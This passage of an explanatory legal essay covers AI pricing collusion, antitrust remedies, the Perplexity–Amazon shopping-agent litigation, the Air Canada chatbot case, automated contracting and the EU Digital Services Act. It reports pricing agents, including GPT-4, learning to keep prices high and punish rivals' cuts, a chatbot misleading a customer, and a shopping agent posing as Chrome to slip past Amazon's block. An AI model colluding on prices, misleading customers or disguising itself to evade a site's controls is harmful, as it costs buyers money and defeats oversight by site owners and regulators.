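Suppose the old estimate is 50, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. The program charges a high price, earns 3, and arrives in a situation whose best entry is 60. The term in brackets is 3 + 0.95 × 60 = 60, so the new estimate is 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51. If the program instead undercuts the other seller, it earns 5 at once, but the other seller responds with a cut, leaving a situation whose best entry is only 50. The term in brackets is then 5 + 0.95 × 50 = 52.5, so the estimate of long-run profit is lower even though the immediate profit is higher. The program can therefore learn to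 avoid price wars although nobody programmed it to.

### The simulations by Calvano and colleagues

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let such programs compete in a simulated market. In the main version, two sellers offered similar products that cost 1 to make. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored both sellers' last prices, which gave it 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries. The programs often chose prices at random at first, but did so less often as they learned. They could not send each other messages, and nobody gave them a model of demand or told them to cooperate.

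The researchers knew the market's demand and costs because they had written them. They could therefore calculate two benchmarks: the profit when neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone, and the profit if a single owner set both prices. The first required a price of about 1.47 and the second a price of about 1.92. They measured the result as a share of the distance between the two:

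Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ measures where profits fall on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. If competition would yield a profit of 10, a monopoly would yield 20, and the programs earn 18 on average, then Δ = (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8. The sellers have captured 80 per cent of the extra profit they could have gained by acting as one.

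With two sellers, Δ was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. In one representative setting, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Adding sellers helped buyers but didn't bring prices down to the competitive level.

High prices alone don't establish collusion. Badly trained programs could also charge too much because they never learned that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' behavior had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in the next period. Both then raised their prices gradually, returning to near the old level within several periods. In the great majority of runs, the forced cut cost the seller more than it gained. The programs had learned something like the petrol station owners' reasoning, including when to end a price war.

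### Long training and special settings

In the representative setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years. At one change a minute, it would take about 590 days, and demand would have to stay the same throughout. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm.

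A seller could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation first, but the high prices the program learns to keep there may not last against real competitors. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) took programs that had learned to keep prices high against one opponent and matched them with opponents they hadn't trained against. Prices fell to the competitive level because the programs had adapted too closely to their original opponents. When the researchers restricted the strategies the programs could learn, prices stayed high against new opponents too. So the risk may be greatest where companies choose similar designs, which is also where investigators might find evidence of coordination between people.

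Other critics doubt that the programs had learned to collude. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied programs that traded stored electricity and attributed the high prices to too little experimentation. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, showed that prices can fall much closer to the competitive level if designers let a program work out what other prices would have earned. A standard Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged.

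These results weaken the claim that self-learning programs will collude wherever companies use them. They also show that engineers have some control, because they choose how much a program experiments, how it updates and which strategies it can use, and several of these settings change what customers pay.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues looked for the effect in a real market in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (circulated in 2020, published in 2024). Pricing software that could learn became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017. No public record listed which stations had bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in several aspects of a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to competitors. Stations might also adopt the software because their local market was changing, so the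 researchers relied on adoption across a station's whole brand, which reflects decisions at headquarters more than local conditions.

In the 2020 version, margins at adopting stations rose by about 9 per cent on average, but did not rise at those without local competitors. Where only two stations competed, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

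This pattern is the best field evidence that learning programs can weaken competition. If the software had merely been better at predicting demand, a station with no competitors should have gained too. The delay also fits programs that take time to learn. But the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not examine how it worked, so they could not repeat the forced price cut. Two stations that bought from the same supplier might also have had more in common than two separate programs would.

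### Language models that set prices

A company can now use a large language model that is already trained to set its prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this kind of pricing in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4. In a simulated market like Calvano's, each model received past prices and profits, wrote notes to use later and chose the next price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

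Two models competing in this way settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 periods, a tiny fraction of what Q-learning needs. Small differences in the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went. Prices were higher when the instructions included a warning not to undermine profitability than when they included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, but they stayed above the competitive level in both cases. The models' notes also mentioned avoiding price wars, and prices changed when the researchers inserted text about such wars into the notes.

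The study is a better answer to the objection about long training than to the one about special settings, because its market was still simple, stable and invented. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the results don't establish how current models would behave. They do clearly show part of the operator's role, since a manager who types "do not undermine profitability" has chosen words that can raise prices, perhaps without realizing it.

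Later theoretical work suggests that investigators who look for punishment may miss some of the problem. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, a 2025 conference paper by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, considers two sellers who choose their pricing software in turn. The first uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time does about as well as the best single price it could have charged throughout. The second then picks the prices that earn it the most against that algorithm. Prices end up close to monopoly levels, although each seller is only pursuing its own profit and neither program contains a threat to punish the other seller.

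### Known sellers and no violation

Section 1 does not prohibit high prices. As Bea explains, it even allows "consciously parallel" conduct, in which competitors watch each other and knowingly make the same choice. The Third Circuit agreed and required additional evidence of an agreement. It found enough in the alleged exchange of private data, the dealings with Cendyn and the decision to keep prices high while rooms stood empty. Sellers whose separate programs learned from public prices would have no common supplier, exchange no private data and hold no meetings. European competition law has a similar gap, because it requires an agreement, a decision by an association or a "concerted practice" between companies, unless one of them dominates the market.

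Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's competition division, gave a reason for the rule in 1962. He argued that a court could not sensibly order a company to ignore how its competitors would respond to its prices. Any seller with few competitors has to consider their response, so punishing a company for doing so would punish ordinary business judgement, and the judge would end up setting the price.

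The gap here is mainly in the law, unlike Matthias's responsibility gap. Each seller chose profit as the goal, can see its own prices and margins, and can set a maximum price or switch the program off. A court could easily identify the defendants, but there would be no agreement to hold them liable for. The FTC's claim over Project Nessie avoids this problem because an unfair method of competition doesn't require an agreement.

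The sellers have a better excuse when it comes to knowledge. Calvano's measure requires the competitive profit, which the researchers could calculate because they had invented the market. The owner of a petrol station can see that margins have risen by a quarter but may not know whether the cause is the software, a rival's bad management or a change in demand. It would be unfair to require someone to keep prices "competitive" if they can't tell what the competitive price is. A duty to investigate why margins rose just after the software arrived would be more reasonable.

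### Three kinds of remedy

| Remedy | Landlords pooling private data | Separate programs that learn | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the company that uses the program | Produces records for investigators | Gives someone a reason to check | The company may not know the competitive price |
| Tests of the algorithm or its prices | Possible, but documents and witnesses may be enough | Reaches conduct without an agreement | Needs a workable standard for failing |
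| Bans on certain inputs | Removes the private data | Works only if public prices are covered too | Can also prevent price cuts |

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors support the first approach. They compare a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant under a firm's direction, so a firm can't escape liability by saying that software set the price. The pricing is therefore the firm's own conduct, but under current law this helps only when there is an agreement or concerted practice to prove. A stronger duty would require the company to record the program's objective, test it against likely competitors and explain a lasting rise in margins to a regulator.

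Testing pricing programs would change the law more. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington argued that courts look for an agreement partly because they can't observe a manager's strategy. But they can examine a program's strategy by reading its code or feeding it prices and watching how it responds. He proposed banning the use of programs that reward competitors for high prices and punish them for low ones. That ban would catch Calvano's programs but probably miss the pair that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe.

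*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proposes a test that needs only the seller's data. For each price a seller charged, an auditor checks whether it would have earned more by consistently charging some other price on those occasions. A seller that keeps passing up such gains fails. This is stricter than the no-regret standard, which compares the seller's earnings only with what one fixed price would have earned over the whole period and lets an opponent lead the program into high prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang admit that a seller can cheat by overstating its costs, so an auditor must also check whether the claimed costs are reasonable.

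Bans on inputs are the simplest rules to write. RealPage's settlement bans the use of competing landlords' current private data. New York went further in 2025 by banning rent-setting software that collects data from two or more landlords and returns recommendations. Neither rule would affect a shop whose own program reads competitors' public prices. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) consider stopping programs from responding to public prices too. This would prevent a program from punishing a competitor's price cut, but also from matching it, which benefits many customers.

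### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules can point out that the evidence of danger from self-learning programs consists of simulations and one inferred pattern in petrol prices. They can also cite a theoretical paper, *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019), which, as the Third Circuit noted, found that better forecasts can make collusion harder. When a program predicts that customers are about to pay more, each seller has more to gain by undercutting the others.

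Rules about shared software could also cover harmless tools. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels in Atlantic City, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using spreadsheets with the same formulas. The Third Circuit thought the comparison left out the pooled data, and it was right about that complaint. The objection is stronger against AB 325, whose definition includes public data, although the requirement of an agreement or coercion should protect most ordinary users. Bea adds that if competitors couldn't use the same adviser, some would have to use a worse one.

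RealPage also argues that its software's recommendations are protected speech, and in November 2025 it sued on that ground to block New York's law. The argument isn't absurd, since a recommended rent does give a landlord information. But it would be odd for the Constitution to protect a recommendation from software if a person could be punished for making the same one.

The objections are weakest against rules on competitors' current private data, because landlords can forecast demand without knowing a competitor's latest vacancies. They are much stronger against a ban on high prices that a program learned by itself, because a judge who found such prices unlawful would still have to tell the seller what to charge instead. A duty to test programs and keep records avoids that problem, and it would give researchers data they now have to infer from how petrol stations set prices.

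## Shopping agents and chatbots that act for someone

A petrol station's pricing program sets that station's own prices, but a shopping agent places orders in a customer's name, using a model run by one company in a shop owned by another. A company's chatbot can also make a promise that no employee approved. If the order or promise is wrong, a court has to decide whose act it was before it can hold anyone responsible.

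### How Perplexity's agent shops on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, makes a web browser called Comet. It runs on the customer's own computer, much as Google Chrome does, and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* notes that the Assistant stays off until the user clicks a tab. A purchase on Amazon then goes roughly like this:

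1. The customer logs in to Amazon with her own password and tells the Assistant what to buy.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on how to move around the site.
4. The Assistant follows them in the customer's browser, and the cycle repeats until it has placed the order.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief in which the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others say that Amazon's servers deal with the customer's computer throughout and that Perplexity's servers never contact them directly.

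Amazon objected to the Assistant being used in its store. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Comet had been passing itself off as Google Chrome, although Amazon's terms require agents to act openly. Amazon said it had blocked Comet in August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got round the block.

Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that Perplexity chose not to identify the Assistant in this text, and that identifying it would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity therefore had a reason not to identify its agent, whether or not the agent did any harm. Amazon had a commercial reason to object. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reported Perplexity's statement that agents "don't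 have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertisements.

### The March ban

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and under a similar California law. The federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It also lets a victim sue if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued, according to Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant*. She followed a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. Facebook users had willingly given Power Ventures their passwords, but Facebook could still withdraw the company's permission to access its site, Mondaq explains. On this reasoning,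 the Assistant needed Amazon's consent as well as the customer's.

IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Perplexity didn't bypass any barrier, because the account holder had given it access. That is a good answer to an accusation of breaking in, but a weaker one to the complaint that Perplexity ignored Amazon, the site's owner. A gym can ask a guest to leave even if a member let them in.

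An appeals panel had suspended the ban by 17 March, leaving it little time to take effect, SiliconANGLE reported in *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

### The August reversal

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the ban. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on what it means to "access" a computer. The Supreme Court has interpreted the word to mean entering a system or a part of one, and the statute punishes "whoever" does so without permission. Smith took "whoever" to mean a person, which in law includes a company. He called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

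Perplexity counts as a person in this sense, but Smith held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers. On that reasoning, the customer entered them with the Assistant's help. Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The California claim also failed. State law there defines access more broadly, but it still requires identifying the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

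Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. If Perplexity were an intruder, its customers might be criminals for helping it, and he thought Congress probably didn't want that.

Calling the Assistant a tool rules it out as the accountable operator, but leaves open which of the two parties directing it is the operator. The customer asks for washing powder, and Perplexity's servers tell the Assistant how to get it. The court wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and depends on both of them (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction and holds Perplexity agentic Assistant did not likely*, 2026). The court chose between them by asking whose computer communicated with Amazon's.

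Checking whether instructions from Perplexity's servers travel through the customer's laptop or go straight to Amazon is a sensible way to decide who entered a computer, but a poor way to decide who made a mistake, because a wrong instruction is just as wrong by either route. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for a different result if an agent has more autonomy or its developer's servers contact the shop directly. Two agents could therefore make the same bad purchase, with only one violating the hacking law.

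The opinion discusses blame once. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price, which would spoil shopping on its site. The judges thought this harm rather abstract, partly because, according to SCC Online's summary, customers who chose to use the Assistant would hold it responsible. The judges were predicting whom disappointed shoppers would blame and did not rule on who would have to compensate them.

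### What the ruling leaves undecided

Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling interprets two computer-crime statutes and decides only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to justify an early ban. It does not settle who pays for a mistaken purchase. The court also left open whether Perplexity might owe compensation for the Assistant's actions under tort law, which covers careless and other wrongful harm. It added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

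The footnote matters most to customers. Goldman, in comments printed with McCarthy's article, asks what happens to users if Perplexity isn't liable, since Amazon could try to enforce its terms against them. He also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy up seats. He suggests that if a developer does enough for its users, a court may treat the developer as the one who acted, but nobody yet knows how much is enough.

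Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with claims that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says the new approach relies on contract law instead of hacking law.

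At a November hearing, the trial judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might survive (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee who enters Amazon's site for work is a user acting for Perplexity, so the August reasoning would protect the company less. On 1 December the judge narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Those claims would be strongest if Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's when a customer uses the Assistant on one of these devices.

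Amazon has also used its terms directly. On 20 September 2026 it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use those details without seeing them. Although the dispute was with Meta, Amazon cited its contract with customers. The message Muse's users received said that an unauthorised agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

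### An airline and its chatbot

Air Canada had no separate user to blame when its chatbot made a mistake. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book flights between Vancouver and Toronto. The chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of his ticket date, even if he had already travelled. Its answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline stated that it did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

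The airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered him a $200 coupon. He turned it down and took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal said the airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". The well-known claim that Air Canada blamed its chatbot is based on the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's argument.

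The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and the airline as responsible for everything on the website. It then applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation:

- Air Canada owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that its information was accurate.
- The chatbot's statement was wrong, and the airline had not taken that care.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, since he had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.
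- He had lost money as a result.

He received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. With interest and fees, the airline owed him $812.02.

The decision binds no other court, and it does not make a company liable for every false statement by a chatbot. Because the claim was for negligence, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence. The tribunal asked Air Canada for an account, but the company offered almost none, giving no information about how its chatbot worked, and it lost.

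The tribunal and the Ninth Circuit both declined to treat software as an actor. They attributed its acts to different kinds of party because Air Canada was using its chatbot to serve customers, while Comet's customer was using the Assistant to shop. If the rule is that whoever uses a tool is responsible for what it does, a shopper answers for her agent just as a company answers for its chatbot. But the shopper only clicked on a tab, while the company chose and configured its software and could test it.

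### Contracts between computers

Legislators adopted a rule like this long before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every American state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start or answer a transaction without a person's review. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody knew about their actions or the resulting terms. Under the official comments, an electronic agent's actions count as those of the person using it because a tool has no will of its own. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly upholds contracts that electronic agents make if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

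Calling shopping software an "agent" can mislead, because in one respect the law protects a customer less when she sends software than when she sends a person. Suppose she sends a human assistant to buy one blender and he buys ten. The shop may still be able to hold her to the purchase if she had led it to believe he had the authority, but she can seek compensation from him because he disobeyed her. She cannot seek it from a program, which owes her no duties and has no money.

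The drafters wrote in their comments that artificial intelligence could one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition. Matthias made his argument about learning machines five years later.

#### Quoine v. B2C2

Attribution determines who is bound, but some disputes also depend on what that party knew, as in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's highest court. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut its platform off from outside market prices. The platform then automatically closed some customers' positions by trading with B2C2's program, because almost no other offers were available. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 10 bitcoin each, around 250 times the market rate.

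Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine replied that its customers would never have knowingly paid such a price. In Singapore, one side's mistake about a term can make a contract void if the other side actually knew of the mistake. But nobody at either company knew about these trades when the programs made them.

The majority examined the state of mind of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software, from the time he wrote it up to the trades. They asked whether he had known that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had set out to profit from that. The judges accepted that he had chosen 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for when the program lacked market data, to protect B2C2 and not to exploit a mistake. They also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. They upheld the trades and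 found Quoine liable for reversing them.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have concluded that a price 250 times too high was plainly the result of some fault, so Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority's approach suits programs like B2C2's, which always give the same output for the same input. A programmer who writes a fallback price has at least thought about when it might apply. A shopping agent built on a language model may order ten blenders although no programmer ever considered blenders or wrote a rule about quantities. A court that asked what the programmer knew would then nearly always find that the programmer knew of no mistake, and the mistaken contract would stand. Mance's approach works better here because it is based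 on the transaction itself. Its drawback is that traders want to know when a sale is final, without arguing afterwards about how strange a price has to be to undo it.

The United Nations' commission on trade law combined parts of both approaches in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The model law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system, unless the parties agree otherwise. Under a provision that countries may choose to adopt, the other side may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that side knew or should have known this. For example, a shop that received an order for ten thousand blenders from a private household would have reason to suspect that the household had not expected its system to place the order.

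### One blender or ten

An order for ten blenders is a harder case, because people sometimes buy ten of something. Suppose an American customer asks her agent for one blender at $40. The agent enters a quantity of ten, passes the shop's confirmation page and pays $400 with her card, including $360 for the nine she didn't ask for.

#### The customer and the shop

The shop has an order for ten blenders from her account, in her name. Under the electronic-agent rules, she has probably agreed to buy them. Amazon's terms also make customers responsible for everything that happens under their account.

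Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can cancel the error's effect if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the error promptly, return the goods as instructed, and not have used them. The rule clearly helps someone who types 10 instead of 1 on a badly designed page. It fits this customer poorly, because her own software made the error and the shop's confirmation page offered a chance to correct it, though only the Assistant saw that page.

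She might also rely on the general law of mistake, which can release one side from a contract if the other had reason to know of the error. That law has helped sellers who listed obviously wrong prices, such as the penny prices on Amazon, but an order for ten blenders gives a shop little reason to suspect a mistake.

She will probably return them. Many shops accept unused goods within a few weeks, so she would lose only the postage and perhaps a restocking fee. The European Union gives consumers the right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. American law has no such general right, and shops everywhere tend not to accept returns of fresh food, tickets and personalised goods. If the agent had ordered ten birthday cakes, the customer would have had to try to recover her money some other way.

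#### The customer and the payment company

American law limits a customer's loss when someone uses her card without authority, but it protects her far less when someone she allowed to use it exceeds her instructions. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic payments, a customer who lends her debit card to a relative or colleague is "fully liable" if that person exceeds her instructions, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it.

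A bank could say the same of an agent to which she gave her card details. It might even argue that the agent's transfer wasn't unauthorised. The regulation defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the customer initiated, and if software is only a tool, no such person exists. The Ninth Circuit limited its reasoning to the hacking laws, so a bank couldn't simply cite the August ruling, but it could make a similar argument.

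With a credit card, she can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed, so she has an argument if she refuses the parcel at the door. If she accepts it, the shop can show that the delivery matched the order. If the bank wrongly treats the charge as fraud, it will usually take the money back from the shop, which may not get the blenders back either.

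#### The customer and the developer

The developer's terms will usually limit its liability, even though it wrote the software that misread her request and so seems the natural party to pay. OpenAI's consumer terms during 2025, for example, capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. The Ninth Circuit left open tort claims, among others, but a customer who lost $360 would spend far more than that on a lawsuit.

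Developers can reduce such errors with little effort by making the agent stop and ask. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said it had trained the agent to request permission before consequential actions such as a purchase. A good confirmation screen would show the quantity in large type. If the customer instead had to approve a long summary at the end of a task she had delegated to save time, she would be left in the moral crumple zone, having formally agreed to something she didn't notice.

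#### Records of what the customer allowed

Payment and technology companies have begun designing records that could settle what the customer authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed statements called mandates. The customer signs the final basket if she is present, or signs conditions such as a price limit and a time if she wants the agent to buy later without her. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe published the same month, uses a payment token that works only at a named shop, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. In March 2026 Mastercard and Google presented Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, her instructions and the resulting transaction in a record that is hard to alter.

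A $50 limit would have stopped the $400 payment no matter what the agent had misread. If she had signed an instruction to buy one blender and the agent had ordered ten, the two records would at least prove that the agent had gone wrong. If she had signed the basket of ten, her signature would prove that she had approved it, but not that she had read it.

These records don't help with an agent that presents itself as an ordinary browser, because the shop sees only a customer placing an order. This is a better reason than the hacking argument for Amazon to want agents to identify themselves. But a shop can also easily exclude an agent that identifies itself for competing with the shop's own advertising.

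A record also leaves open who should pay once it has shown who erred. Under current terms, the loss is likely to fall as follows:

| What happened | Who could most easily have prevented it | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked for ten by mistake | Customer | Customer |
| The agent misread "one", and the customer approved a basket of ten | Developer, then customer | Customer |
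| The agent misread "one" and bought ten without asking | Developer | Customer |
| The same, but the shop takes nine back free of charge | Developer | Shop |

In the last two rows, the loss falls on someone who could do little to prevent it. The customer never saw the quantity, and the shop received a normal order. The developer could have set a limit or had the agent ask a question. It could also have tested the agent over many thousands of purchases to see how often it gets quantities wrong, which no single customer can do. The traders in the penny sales were in a similar position when they lost stock because a supplier's software failed.

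If developers had to pay whenever a signed record showed that the agent exceeded its instructions, the cost would fall on those who control the agent. Developers could fairly object that customers' instructions are often vague. "Get some batteries" doesn't specify a quantity, and a customer who regrets a purchase has an incentive to say that her agent misunderstood. Developers might respond by requiring approval for each item, which would remove much of the point of having an agent. But these objections are much weaker when the customer has signed for one blender and the agent has bought ten.

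## How the EU's Digital Services Act assigns and checks responsibility

For the largest online platforms, the European Union has settled much of the question of who is responsible before a dispute reaches court. Its Digital Services Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), puts a list of duties on the "provider" of each service, in practice the company that runs it. The heaviest duties apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these companies and can fine them.

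The company is responsible for the whole service, so Commission officials don't have to find the engineer who chose a setting. Bovens similarly suggested that a forum could treat an organisation as the actor. Officials also don't have to start from an illegal post, because a company can break the Act through the way its service works overall, even if nobody could sue over any single item. The German court, by contrast, held Meta liable for particular fake advertisements.

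### What the company must do

| Duty | Question it helps to answer | Opacity it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking parameters (Article 27) | Who set the goal | Secrecy, and technical illiteracy if the explanation is clear |
| Assess systemic risks (34) | Who could know | That of machine learning, by measuring overall effects |
| Reduce those risks (35) | Who could change or stop it | None directly |
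| Undergo an independent audit (37) | Who could know | Secrecy and technical illiteracy |
| Offer a feed without profiling (38) | Who could change it | None |
| Give data to regulators and researchers (40) | Who could know | Secrecy, and some of that of machine learning |
| Maintain a compliance function (41) | Who had to answer, inside the company | None |
| Pay fines for breaches (74) | Who had to answer | None |

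Article 27 applies to online platforms generally, not just the largest. Under the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a platform must set out the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language". It must name the most significant criteria and explain why some count for more than others. It need not disclose every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*. A company could therefore truthfully say only that replies matter more than likes, and a reader could not tell from this which of the two posts in the earlier example from X would rank higher.

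Article 34 requires the largest platforms to look for "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to affect those risks critically. The Act never defines the term. Instead it lists four groups of risk, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
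- harm to public health, to children, and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence.

The company has to consider how its recommender contributes to each systemic risk, so it can break the law by failing to assess this. That removes much of the incentive to stay ignorant that a company has when its liability depends on what it knew.

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which can include testing and changing the recommender. If Dyson were right that nobody is at the controls, no company could comply. But *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify how to carry out an assessment, which rights to put first or which indicators show that a platform has infringed them. A company therefore starts by choosing how to measure its own performance.

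Article 37 is meant to check those choices. Each year the company hires and pays an independent auditor, who gives an opinion on whether it has met its duties. Letting the company pick its auditor is an obvious weakness, but the auditor can examine material that the company would never publish for fear of helping competitors or spammers. If the auditor finds shortcomings, the company must respond and record what it did in an "audit implementation report", as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes.

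Under Article 38, users of the largest platforms can choose a feed that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. A Commission official told POLITICO that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose it, according to Mediafax's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că își atrage utilizatorii în „găuri de iepure* ("European Commission accuses TikTok of drawing users into rabbit holes"). That would be about 340,000 of the 170 million EU users reported in Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). The rest may prefer the personalised feed or may never have noticed the alternative, but either way they see the feed that TikTok chose as the default.

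Article 40 lets the Commission and national regulators demand data, and makes the company explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Approved researchers can also request data to study systemic risks. *Regulating high-reach AI* points out that platforms' terms of service had long hampered such research, as Hodson's researchers complained in 2015. Verfassungsblog (2023) described researchers' access as another check on the assessments and audits, and as a source of evidence auditors could use.

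Article 41 requires the company to have compliance officers who are independent of the staff running the service. Their head reports directly to the top managers, who must approve the company's policies on risk at least once a year. This makes it harder for those managers to claim later that a risk was another team's responsibility, which helps with the problem of many hands. But the compliance officers can only warn and advise, and have no power under the Act to switch off a feed.

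The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches, and impose further payments for each day of delay. It thus meets Bovens's definition of a forum, while users have a much smaller role.

### Temu and the duty to look

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, reported that this was the largest fine so far under the Act.

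The Commission objected that Temu's 2024 risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from Temu's own site, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act*. A testing organisation bought goods on the Commission's behalf. Many of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu had also failed to properly examine how its recommender and its payments to influencers could spread such products.

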